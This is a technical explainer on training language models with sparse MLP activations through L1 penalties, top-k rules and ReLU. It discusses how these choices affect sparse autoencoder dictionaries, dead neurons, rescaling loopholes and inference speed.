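# Activation sparsity penalties in language model pretraining and their effect on sparse autoencoder dictionaries

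## What is activation sparsity in a language model, and why might it help a later dictionary?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer to produce a prediction. An activation is the number that a single unit in the network outputs for a given token. In most models, almost every unit outputs a nonzero number on every token. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero, and developers can raise it by redesigning the units or by adding a penalty to the training objective.

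Engineers want sparse activations for speed, since a processor can skip a multiplication by zero. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, want them because there is less to explain when only a few units are active on a token. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A model with sparse activations might suit an SAE, or make one unnecessary, depending on how the model stores information.

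Activation sparsity is different from weight sparsity, which is the share of a model's parameters that are zero. A network can have very sparse weights and fully dense activations, or the reverse. A zero parameter is zero for every input, whereas a unit may be inactive on one token and strongly active on the next.

### The residual stream and the MLP block

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a series of blocks around a shared channel, the residual stream. This is a running vector for each token. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), and every block computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, then, the stream is the plain sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Attention blocks move information from one token's stream to another's.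 MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as feed-forward blocks) work on each token separately, in two steps:

h = φ(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h

Here x is the residual vector, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and φ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. The entries of h are the MLP hidden activations, and each entry is a neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The output is the sum h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the i-th column of W_out, so a neuron at zero adds nothing. If eight neurons out of eight thousand are active on a token, the block's output for that token is a sum of eight terms.

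The number of neurons that output zero depends mostly on the activation function φ. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), outputs zero for every negative input. Most current models use smoother functions such as SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e^(−a)) or GELU, which multiplies a by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Both are close to ReLU for large inputs, but they curve smoothly near zero and give small negative outputs for negative inputs. At a = −2, ReLU gives 0, SiLU about −0.24 and GELU about −0.05. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that modern models usually put SiLU or GELU in a gated block, which multiplies two projections of x entry by entry. Such models have many activations near zero but none that are exactly zero.

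In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU and another with ReLU, and found that 0.0002% of activations were exactly zero with SiLU and 94.8% with ReLU. Part of the ReLU figure comes from dead neurons, which never or almost never activate on a large sample of text. A large fraction of the ReLU model's neurons were dead because their input weights were so close to zero. Dead neurons make a layer sparser without making it easier to understand.

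### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents properties of the input, called features, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this word is a surname", and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by the feature's strength. Each neuron also has a direction, which is its own axis in that space. A neuron is monosemantic if its axis lines up with a single feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

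A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

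Storing five features in two dimensions is tolerable only because the features are seldom present together. In this example, the five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with its direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they read 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only feature 2. If the two dimensions are neurons, some polysemanticity is also unavoidable, because five directions cannot all lie along two axes.

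The case for sparse training rests on the gap between how rarely some features appear in text and how often neurons are active. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues point out that a minor public figure probably comes up less than once in a million tokens. Neurons in an ordinary model are active far more often than that, so each neuron can represent many features. In discussing mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each token, they describe superposition as relying on this gap. Training a model so that its neurons are rarely active also narrows the gap, so it should leave less room for superposition.

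This applies more directly to the MLP's hidden layer than to the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. The hidden layer has what researchers call a privileged basis, because the activation function acts on each axis separately. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

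### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a way of finding feature directions after the model has finished training. The researcher freezes the language model, runs it over a large body of text, collects the activation vectors from one place in the network, and trains the SAE to rebuild them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the baseline version as follows:

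Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The vector x is an activation with d entries, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the two b terms are learned offsets. The vector z has n entries, with n usually much larger than d. Each entry of z and its column of W_dec together form a latent. The column gives a direction in activation space, and the entry gives the strength of that direction on this token. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. A latent therefore tends to stay active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

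The loss as written can be lowered without making z sparser, because doubling every decoder column and halving every entry of z leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of each column. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their encoder, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which also avoids L1's tendency to shrink every active latent toward zero.

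These dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and roughly 65% were dead. A transcoder is closely related to an SAE and has the same sparse form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE would reconstruct that output from the output itself.

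### How researchers score a dictionary

An SAE that can use more latents per token nearly always reconstructs its input better, so a reconstruction score is hard to interpret without a measure of sparsity. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active per token, which equals k in a TopK SAE.

For reconstruction, Gao and colleagues divide the SAE's mean squared error by the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation vector x̄ on every token:

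normalized error = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

A score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is no better than the constant guess. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance of the activations, or a normalized error of at most 0.35. Some studies divide by the squared size of the activations instead. That gives a lower number for the same SAE whenever the average activation is far from zero, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Some normalization is essential when the models differ in sparsity, because a model trained with an L1 penalty is likely to have smaller activations, and the raw squared error would then fall even if the dictionary were no better.

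A small error can still fall on something the model relies on. To check, researchers run the language model with x̂ substituted for x and record the rise in its cross-entropy, the loss on next-token prediction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, convert this into a "loss recovered" score:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

H_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and the loss with zeros is 8.0. The reconstruction then raises the loss by 0.2 and scores 0.96. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score well, which is a reason to look at the reconstruction's rise in loss directly.

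These numbers don't measure whether a person could understand the latents. For that, most studies use an automated interpretability score. A language model reads examples of text on which a latent fires and writes a short description, then tries to predict from the description alone where the latent fires in new text. In SAEBench the score is the accuracy of those predictions, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calculates it as the share of test sequences on which the model is right. Cunningham and colleagues used an older version, the correlation between predicted and actual activations. One of their latents, which the model described as marking the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55, and another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. These correlations can't be compared directly with accuracy scores, because 0.5 is a respectable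 correlation but no better than guessing as an accuracy on a balanced test.

The procedure works equally well on neurons, so it is the natural way to compare a sparse model's neurons with an ordinary model's. Like the other scores, it is a proxy, and a dictionary can score higher on it without becoming more useful.

### Sparsity in the model or in the dictionary

An SAE imposes sparsity on its own latents and leaves the language model as it was. The alternative is to impose sparsity on the model's hidden activations while the model trains. The recipe in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses ReLU and adds to the ordinary training loss the average absolute value of the hidden activations, times an adjustable coefficient. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a top-k rule:

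MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

This sparse MLP block has almost the same structure as a TopK SAE. Both have a wide layer, a rule that keeps k entries, and a sum of k learned vectors. But the SAE learns to copy activations that already exist, while the MLP block learns whatever helps predict the next token. In the sparse model, the k vectors add up to the block's output exactly, though the constraint may make the model worse at prediction. Training an SAE leaves the original model's predictions unchanged, but the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of each activation.

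In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* described three strategies: train models that have no superposition, decompose an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by changing the model so that it is easier to decompose later. The strong and weak forms of the hypothesis that sparse training helps interpretability correspond to different strategies.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the idea is that sparse training prevents superposition and makes the neurons themselves interpretable, so that nobody needs a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition in their toy networks by adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, though this raised the loss on the task. They expected that something similar could work in real networks, but that it would hurt performance a lot. Korznikov and colleagues recently wrote that when the layer is wide and k is small, "each neuron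 must specialise". "Must" may be too strong, because Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had abandoned this strategy three years earlier after finding that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition. The strong form also concerns only MLP neurons, so the residual stream would still need a dictionary.

The weak form is the combined strategy, in which sparse training leaves less superposition, so that a later SAE needs fewer latents per token to reach the same fidelity. It does not require any single neuron to be interpretable. Elhage and colleagues argued that a light L1 penalty should be able to reduce superposition a little with essentially no effect on performance, because ordinary training settles at the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, and the loss is almost flat near a minimum. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish how much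 superposition can be removed before performance suffers. It also assumes that the penalty acts on superposition, but a network might instead lower the penalty by letting some neurons die.

The weak form predicts that if researchers train matching SAEs on a sparse model and an ordinary one, the sparse model's SAE will have a lower normalized error, or a smaller rise in loss, at the same L0. Such a result would be much better evidence for the weak form if the SAEs were trained on the residual stream than if they were trained on the hidden activations of a layer with a top-k rule. In a top-k layer, a dictionary that merely copies each neuron would reconstruct the activations perfectly with an L0 of k, whatever the neurons respond to, so a good score is almost guaranteed. The residual stream offers no such shortcut because it mixes the outputs of every earlier block, including attention, and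 sparsity in the MLP's hidden layer affects it only indirectly. An improvement there is therefore also less certain.

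## How do L1 penalties and top-k rules produce sparse activations?

An L1 penalty and a top-k rule both leave most neurons at zero on any given token. The penalty adds to the loss in proportion to each neuron's activation, so the number of active neurons depends on how many reduce the rest of the loss enough to offset it. The top-k rule fixes the number in advance, and training determines only which neurons are active. Both methods have side effects, some of which directly affect the activations a later SAE is trained on.

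### The L1 penalty

The training loss in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* is

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/DMN) · Σ_l Σ_m Σ_n |h_l[m, n]|

where h_l[m, n] is the activation of neuron n in layer l on token m, and D, M and N are the numbers of layers, tokens in the batch and neurons per layer. Dividing by DMN turns the sum into an average, so the penalty stays about the same size when the batch or the network grows. The coefficient λ sets its strength.

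A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the penalty is normalized. In a layer of 5,632 neurons, a penalty that sums over neurons is 5,632 times as strong as one that averages over them. The printed formula here averages, but the code may sum. With the recommended λ of 0.00002, the cross-entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 2.255 to 2.297. If training came close to minimizing the total loss, the penalty must have fallen by at least as much as the cross-entropy rose. If the penalty were an average, this would require the average activation in the unpenalized model to be above 2,000, which is implausibly large, whereas a sum would require only about 0.4.

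A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so |h| = h, and the slope of the L1 penalty is the same constant, c = λ/DMN, for every active neuron, whether its activation is 0.01 or 10. A penalty on h² would instead have a slope proportional to h, so the pressure would fade as the activation gets small and would rarely take it all the way to zero.

Suppose that one neuron's activation on one token could vary on its own. Its marginal benefit is the amount by which a slight increase lowers the cross-entropy, per unit of activation. Increasing the activation lowers the total loss while this benefit is above c, the L1 penalty per unit of activation, and decreasing it lowers the loss once the benefit falls below c. If the benefit is still below c when the activation is almost zero, the best activation is exactly zero.

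In a real network, training can't adjust a neuron's activation on one token independently, because the neuron uses the same input weights for all tokens. The penalty's gradient on those weights is c times the sum of the input vectors on which the neuron is active. A step against this gradient lowers the neuron's activation on those inputs and on similar ones. The penalty can therefore reduce the activation to zero on a token where it was useful, if the neuron was also active on many similar tokens where it wasn't.

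In a gated block, the hidden activation is a product, h = u · g, where g = ReLU(x · w_g) is the gate and u is a second projection of x. The penalty in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* applies to this product, so its slope with respect to an open gate is c|u| rather than c. The model can reduce the penalty by closing the gate, which sets h to zero, but it can also shrink u and leave h nonzero.

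### Shrinkage of the surviving activations

The same pressure acts on the neurons that stay on. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with an SAE that has a single latent and a target value of 1. The loss is (1 − h)² + λh. At λ = 1 the minimum is at h = 0.5, even though h = 1 would reconstruct the target perfectly. For a general target a, the best value is

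h = max(a − λ/2, 0)

With λ = 1, targets of 0.4, 1 and 3 give activations of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The same subtraction that produces the zero also makes the other two activations too small, so this shrinkage is hard to avoid in any method that uses L1 to produce zeros.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect in SAEs trained on a toy network. Bal took an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE with about four active latents each, kept the same latents active, and refitted only their magnitudes. The L1 magnitudes rose by 22.5%, while the TopK magnitudes changed by only −0.05%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that an L1 penalty can also leave an SAE with worse directions, which rescaling the latents can't fix. Their remedy is to split the encoder into one part that detects which latents are active and another that estimates their magnitudes, and to penalize only the first.

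Shrinkage is an error in an SAE because the SAE is supposed to reproduce an existing vector. A neuron's activation in a language model has no correct size, and if it shrinks, the neuron's output weights can grow to compensate.

### Why exact zeros need ReLU or a threshold

An L1 penalty alone is not enough to produce exact zeros in practice. With SiLU, zero is the only moderate input that gives an output of zero. The penalty's gradient changes sign at that point, so ordinary training steps overshoot it and leave the activation small but nonzero. With ReLU, every negative input gives an output of zero, so training only has to move a neuron's input below zero.

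Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Bug or Feature²* that in a 124-million-parameter GPT model trained without a sparsity penalty, about 89% of the inputs to the activation function were negative, whether the function was ReLU or GELU. So ReLU output about 89% zeros, while GELU output many small values. The researchers trace the negative inputs to the first steps of training, when the gradients tend to push weights downward. An L1 penalty on a ReLU model is therefore applied to a layer that would be fairly sparse without it.

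A threshold can do the same job without ReLU. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace each activation x with

sign(x) · ReLU(|x| − Δ)

Values between −Δ and Δ become zero, and all others, including large negative ones, move toward zero by Δ. This is the formula from the single-latent example with Δ in place of λ/2, and the model learns a separate Δ for each projection. The accompanying penalty is λ(1 − ŝ), where ŝ is the average of exp(−10|x|) and approximates the share of zeros. This penalty pushes small activations strongly toward zero but, unlike L1, barely affects large ones. Its slope per activation is about 9λ at |x| = 0.01 and about 0.0005λ at |x| = 1.

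### The rescaling loophole

A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output vector v contributes ReLU(w · x)v to the block's output. Since ReLU(a/2) = ReLU(a)/2, halving w and doubling v gives

ReLU(w · x/2) · 2v = ReLU(w · x)v

The contribution is the same for every input, but the activation is half as large. If this happens to every neuron, the L1 penalty halves, but the model's predictions don't change and no new zeros appear. Repeating this ten times makes the penalty about a thousand times smaller. Gated blocks have the same loophole, because the model can halve u and double v without changing the gate.

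SAE designers close this loophole by controlling the length of the decoder columns. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that the loophole affects any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero, unless something restricts the weights. The language-model recipe above doesn't restrict the output weights, but it does use weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training.

As *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) sets out, weight decay in a ReLU network amounts to a charge on ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² for each neuron. Take a neuron whose input and output weights both have length 1, and scale them by s and 1/s. The L1 cost is then proportional to s, while the decay cost is proportional to s² + 1/s². Suppose the L1 cost is 1 at s = 1 and the decay coefficient is 0.1:

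| Scale of input weights, s | L1 cost | Decay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.86 |

Halving the input weights lowers the sum of the L1 and weight-decay terms, but halving them again raises it. The minimum is at s ≈ 0.56, where the L1 penalty has fallen by 44% without adding any zero activations. If the L1 penalty starts at 0.1, the minimum is at s ≈ 0.9, and rescaling reduces the penalty by only about 10%. Weight decay therefore limits how much rescaling can reduce the penalty but doesn't prevent it, and it is less effective when the penalty is stronger.

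These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. The AdamW optimizer, which most language-model developers use, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss, so the two penalties don't simply add up. Weight decay may also limit changes of scale less in a deep network. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a deep network can spread a change of scale over many layers, and that the extra weight-decay penalty then approaches zero as depth increases.

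Another solution is a penalty that doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. The Hoyer penalty, which *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) applies to activations, is the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Halving the activations (3, 4, 0, 0) to (1.5, 2, 0, 0) halves the L1 norm but leaves the Hoyer penalty at (7/5)² = 1.96. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) found that a Hoyer penalty gave sparser activity and lower error than L1 at one matched setting, though in a physics-modelling network very different from a language model. A simpler fix would be to borrow the method used for SAEs and multiply each neuron's activation by the L2 norm of its output vector before summing the penalty.

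Because of the loophole, a falling L1 term is poor evidence that a model has become sparser. The count of exact zeros is a better measure.

### The top-k rule, step by step

In the forward pass, a top-k layer keeps its k largest activations, and without a penalty, shrinking them does not in itself lower the loss. The difficulty is in the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to update each weight.

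The table shows four neurons in a layer with ReLU and k = 2. The third row is the derivative of the loss with respect to each neuron's output, so a negative number means a larger output would reduce the loss. For simplicity, these derivatives are the same in every case.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to ReLU | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Output after top-k | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
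| Derivative at the output | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Gradient received, plain top-k | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient received, straight-through | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient received, halfway through annealing | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0 |

Under the plain rule, only A and B learn from this token. Raising C would have helped more than raising any of the other three, but C receives no gradient. C can still be selected later if B's value falls, or if C's weights change through training on other tokens where it was selected.

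The straight-through estimator ignores the selection step during the backward pass, so C receives its full gradient and rises until it displaces B. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, use this method in a model that applies top-k to the input of every linear projection and ranks activations by absolute value. In a 300-million-parameter version that kept half of its activations, the plain rule left much smaller gradients in the lowest layers, and the straight-through estimator largely restored them. However, the estimator's gradient is wrong for the function the model computes, since raising C from 0.40 to 0.41 would leave its output at zero. Richter and colleagues use a threshold that lets through part of the gradient, depending on how far an activation falls short. An activation exactly at the threshold receives half its gradient, one that is 0.1 below receives about 12%, and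 one that is 0.3 below receives almost none.

Annealing starts with an ordinary dense layer and phases the rule in. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, compute

y = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x) · [1 if x is among the k largest, otherwise 0]

where f is the activation function and α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training, or 4,000 of their 20,000 steps. Selected neurons keep their full output throughout. The others output α times their usual value and receive α times their usual gradient, so at α = 0.5 neuron C outputs 0.2. Takahashi and colleagues report that this greatly improved convergence. The gradient is correct for the function the model computes at each stage, apart from the jumps when two neurons swap places. But the help ends when α reaches zero, and after that C is back under the plain rule.

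With top-k, those jumps never go away. If B is at 0.50 and C at 0.49, a tiny change in the input can swap their order, and the block's output then switches abruptly from one neuron's vector to the other's. According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, such discontinuities may slow training. L1 with ReLU avoids this because a neuron's activation shrinks to zero before the neuron switches off.

### Dead neurons and resampling

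Neuron D receives no gradient in any row of the table because ReLU is flat below zero, and skipping the selection step doesn't change that. If a neuron's input is negative on every token, neither the prediction loss nor the L1 penalty can change its input weights. It may recover if earlier layers change what it receives, but it often stays dead.

With L1, neurons die early in training. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, both the sparsity and the share of dead neurons settled within about the first 1,000 steps, and at the recommended λ more than 30% of neurons were dead. The paper tests two remedies. The first delays the penalty until the neurons have learned something, with 5,000 steps without a penalty followed by 5,000 steps of gradual increase. Almost no neurons died, but the final model averaged 108 active neurons per layer for each token, against 29 with the standard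 recipe, even though its final λ was 15 times as large. The second remedy, which worked better, replaces the gate weights of each dead neuron after every step with 90% of their current value plus 10% random noise. This also prevented nearly all the deaths, and the average stayed at 29.

The contrast between these remedies suggests that L1 penalties can produce sparse activations without killing neurons. Whether neurons die also matters for interpretability, because two models with the same average number of active neurons can differ greatly in how many neurons they use across all inputs.

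A neuron in a top-k layer can die even when its input is positive, because under the plain rule it gets no gradient if it never ranks among the top k. SAE developers often train inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. A language model has no reconstruction target, so that fix doesn't carry over directly. Korznikov and colleagues use resampling instead. Every 1,000 steps, they randomly reinitialize any neuron that fires on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. In their main model, which keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons, the average neuron fires on about 1 token in 1,000, so the cutoff catches only neurons that fire about 200 times less often than average. At the end of training, 3.5% of neurons were dead. With twice as many neurons and the same k, 22.9% were dead, so resampling doesn't solve the problem at every width.

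Resampling can erase neurons that represent rare features, because a neuron for a feature that appears only once in a million tokens looks dead by this test.

Another option is to replace ReLU's gradient with a smooth one. Shvetsov and colleagues tested a function that gives the same output as ReLU but passes a gradient back to inactive neurons. It barely changed their GPT model's loss (3.291 against 3.290) but lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 51.5%.

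### A varying count or a fixed one

An L1 penalty discourages activation without fixing how many neurons are active, so the number can differ from token to token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fragments of web links such as "doi" activated few neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Developers can't set the average number of active neurons directly, so they have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

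A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations for every token, regardless of how many neurons the token needs. With k = 8, a token that needs only 3 neurons will usually activate the 5 with the next-largest activations as well, while a token that needs 20 will lose 12. If ReLU is applied first, fewer than k neurons may be active because too few have positive inputs, but this is probably uncommon in a layer of thousands. The extra neurons could make interpretation harder, since some of a neuron's weakest activations may reflect only a lack of larger activations elsewhere in the layer.

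Top-k also changes the effect of rescaling. In a plain ReLU layer, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the function. In a top-k layer, the same change raises the neuron's rank, so it is selected more often, in place of other neurons. Top-k ranks neurons by activation size, which can differ from the size of the vector each neuron adds to the stream. A TopK SAE whose decoder columns all have length 1 doesn't have this mismatch.

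### Why the location of the penalty matters

Both methods treat sparsity as zeros along particular axes, so they make sense only where the choice of axes affects what the model computes. It does in an MLP's hidden layer. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotation has changed the layer's output.

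On the residual stream, an L1 penalty or top-k rule can treat two vectors differently even when they carry the same information. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1 and one nonzero entry. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but an L1 norm of 1.41 and two nonzero entries. A top-k rule with k = 1 would keep the first vector whole and remove half the squared length of the second. But if R is the rotation and each matrix W that reads from the stream is replaced by RᵀW, the next block receives the same input, because (xR)(RᵀW) = xW (*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, 2026). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a 200-million-parameter model whose normalization layers treat all axes alike. They rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and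 the loss barely moved from its baseline of 3.02.

Training can therefore also lower an L1 penalty on the residual stream by rotating the whole stream until its most common directions lie along the axes, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Weight decay does not prevent this, because rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. The rotation might even be useful, since it would make some coordinates easier to interpret. But if the stream is in superposition, it has more features than axes, so not every feature can have its own axis.

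In real models, the axes of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found a few coordinates with extremely large values, which shouldn't happen if the axes were arbitrary, and provisionally attributed them to the Adam optimizer, which scales its steps separately for each parameter. More recently, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual coordinates in one model with the most similar coordinates in others. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but real, since it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A top-k rule in the stream would make the axes matter much more. Takahashi and colleagues applied one to the outputs of whole layers, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, and rotating the stream in such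 a model would change which coordinates are kept.

Sparse activations in the MLP's hidden layer don't make the residual stream sparse. Suppose only one neuron is active, with strength 2 and output vector (0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2). The block then adds (0.6, −0.2, 1.0, 0.4) to the stream, which has no zero entries. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, each MLP block adds up to 8 such vectors, each with 256 entries. After five layers, the stream contains up to 40 of them, plus the token's embedding and the attention outputs, which the top-k rule doesn't apply to.

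The neurons' output vectors also have to overlap, because each layer has 8,192 neurons and at most 256 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a 256-dimensional stream. Making the hidden layer wider and sparser makes each neuron more specialized, but it also packs more output directions into the same space. An SAE trained on the stream still has to separate these directions, even if fewer are active on each token.

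## What has the return of ReLU for faster inference shown about sparse models?

Most of the evidence about sparse activations in large language models comes from engineers who wanted the models to run faster. They have trained or converted models with billions of parameters, measured how much worse the models became, and released some of them. They were not trying to make the models easier to understand, so their results bear on interpretability only indirectly.

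### Why zeros save work

When a neuron's activation is zero, the processor doesn't need to fetch the neuron's output vector from memory or multiply it by the activation. Skipping the fetch often saves more time than skipping the multiplication. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prox*, when a model generates one token at a time for a few users, moving weights from the GPU's main memory onto the chip takes most of the time.

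A neuron's input weights are harder to skip, because the processor needs them to compute whether the neuron is active. Let d be the width of the residual stream, f the number of neurons, and k the number active on a token. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts 4df operations for an ordinary block and 2d(f + k) for one that skips the output weights of its silent neurons, so the saving is at most half, however small k is.

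Gated blocks can save more. The processor computes the gate for every neuron, and where the gate is zero, it can skip the second projection and the output vector. Those are two of the neuron's three sets of weights, so the saving can approach two-thirds.

Sparsity saves less memory traffic when the processor handles many tokens together, because it has to load a neuron's weights if any token activates that neuron. Suppose each token activates 29 of a layer's 5,632 neurons (0.5%), chosen independently at random. A batch of 512 tokens would then leave only about 7% of the neurons unused. Real tokens have more active neurons in common than this example assumes. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found that ReLU models reuse many of the same neurons from one generated token to the next.

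GPUs are designed to multiply large dense blocks of numbers, so picking out scattered nonzero entries can take longer than multiplying everything, including the zeros. For years this kept very sparse models from being much faster in practice.

### Lazy neurons and ReLUfication

The original transformer used ReLU, so researchers could find sparse activations without inducing them. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that in trained transformers such as T5 (a language model) and ViT (an image model), the vast majority of MLP neurons are inactive on any given token. They called this the lazy neuron phenomenon. Chong You and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, credit this finding with much of the recent interest in activation sparsity.

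Many developers had moved from ReLU to GELU and SiLU, which seemed to train slightly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, argued that these developers had given up a lot of speed for very little benefit. In OPT, a family of open models that use ReLU, they found that more than 90% of the ReLU outputs in every layer were zero. Skipping the output weights that these zeros would multiply cut one model's arithmetic by 32%, from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations per token.

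The researchers also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, each with a different activation function of the form a/(1 + e^(−βa)). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 is close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. The models performed about equally well, and those with larger β had sparser activations. They concede that ReLU may need slightly longer training to catch up.

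Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Mirzadeh and colleagues also converted models that had already been trained. They replaced the models' activation functions with ReLU and trained them a little longer, which they call ReLUfication. A second stage adds another ReLU after each normalization layer, which makes the inputs to the attention and MLP blocks sparse as well.

| Model | Zeros in the MLP's hidden layer | Operations per token (billions) | Average accuracy |
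|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, first stage | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, both stages | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, first stage | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, both stages | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

The extra training took 30 billion tokens for the first stage and 50 billion for the second, or 3–5% of the trillion tokens Llama was originally trained on. Both models lost 2 points of accuracy over the two stages. The researchers think part of this loss comes from the short fine-tuning, not from ReLU.

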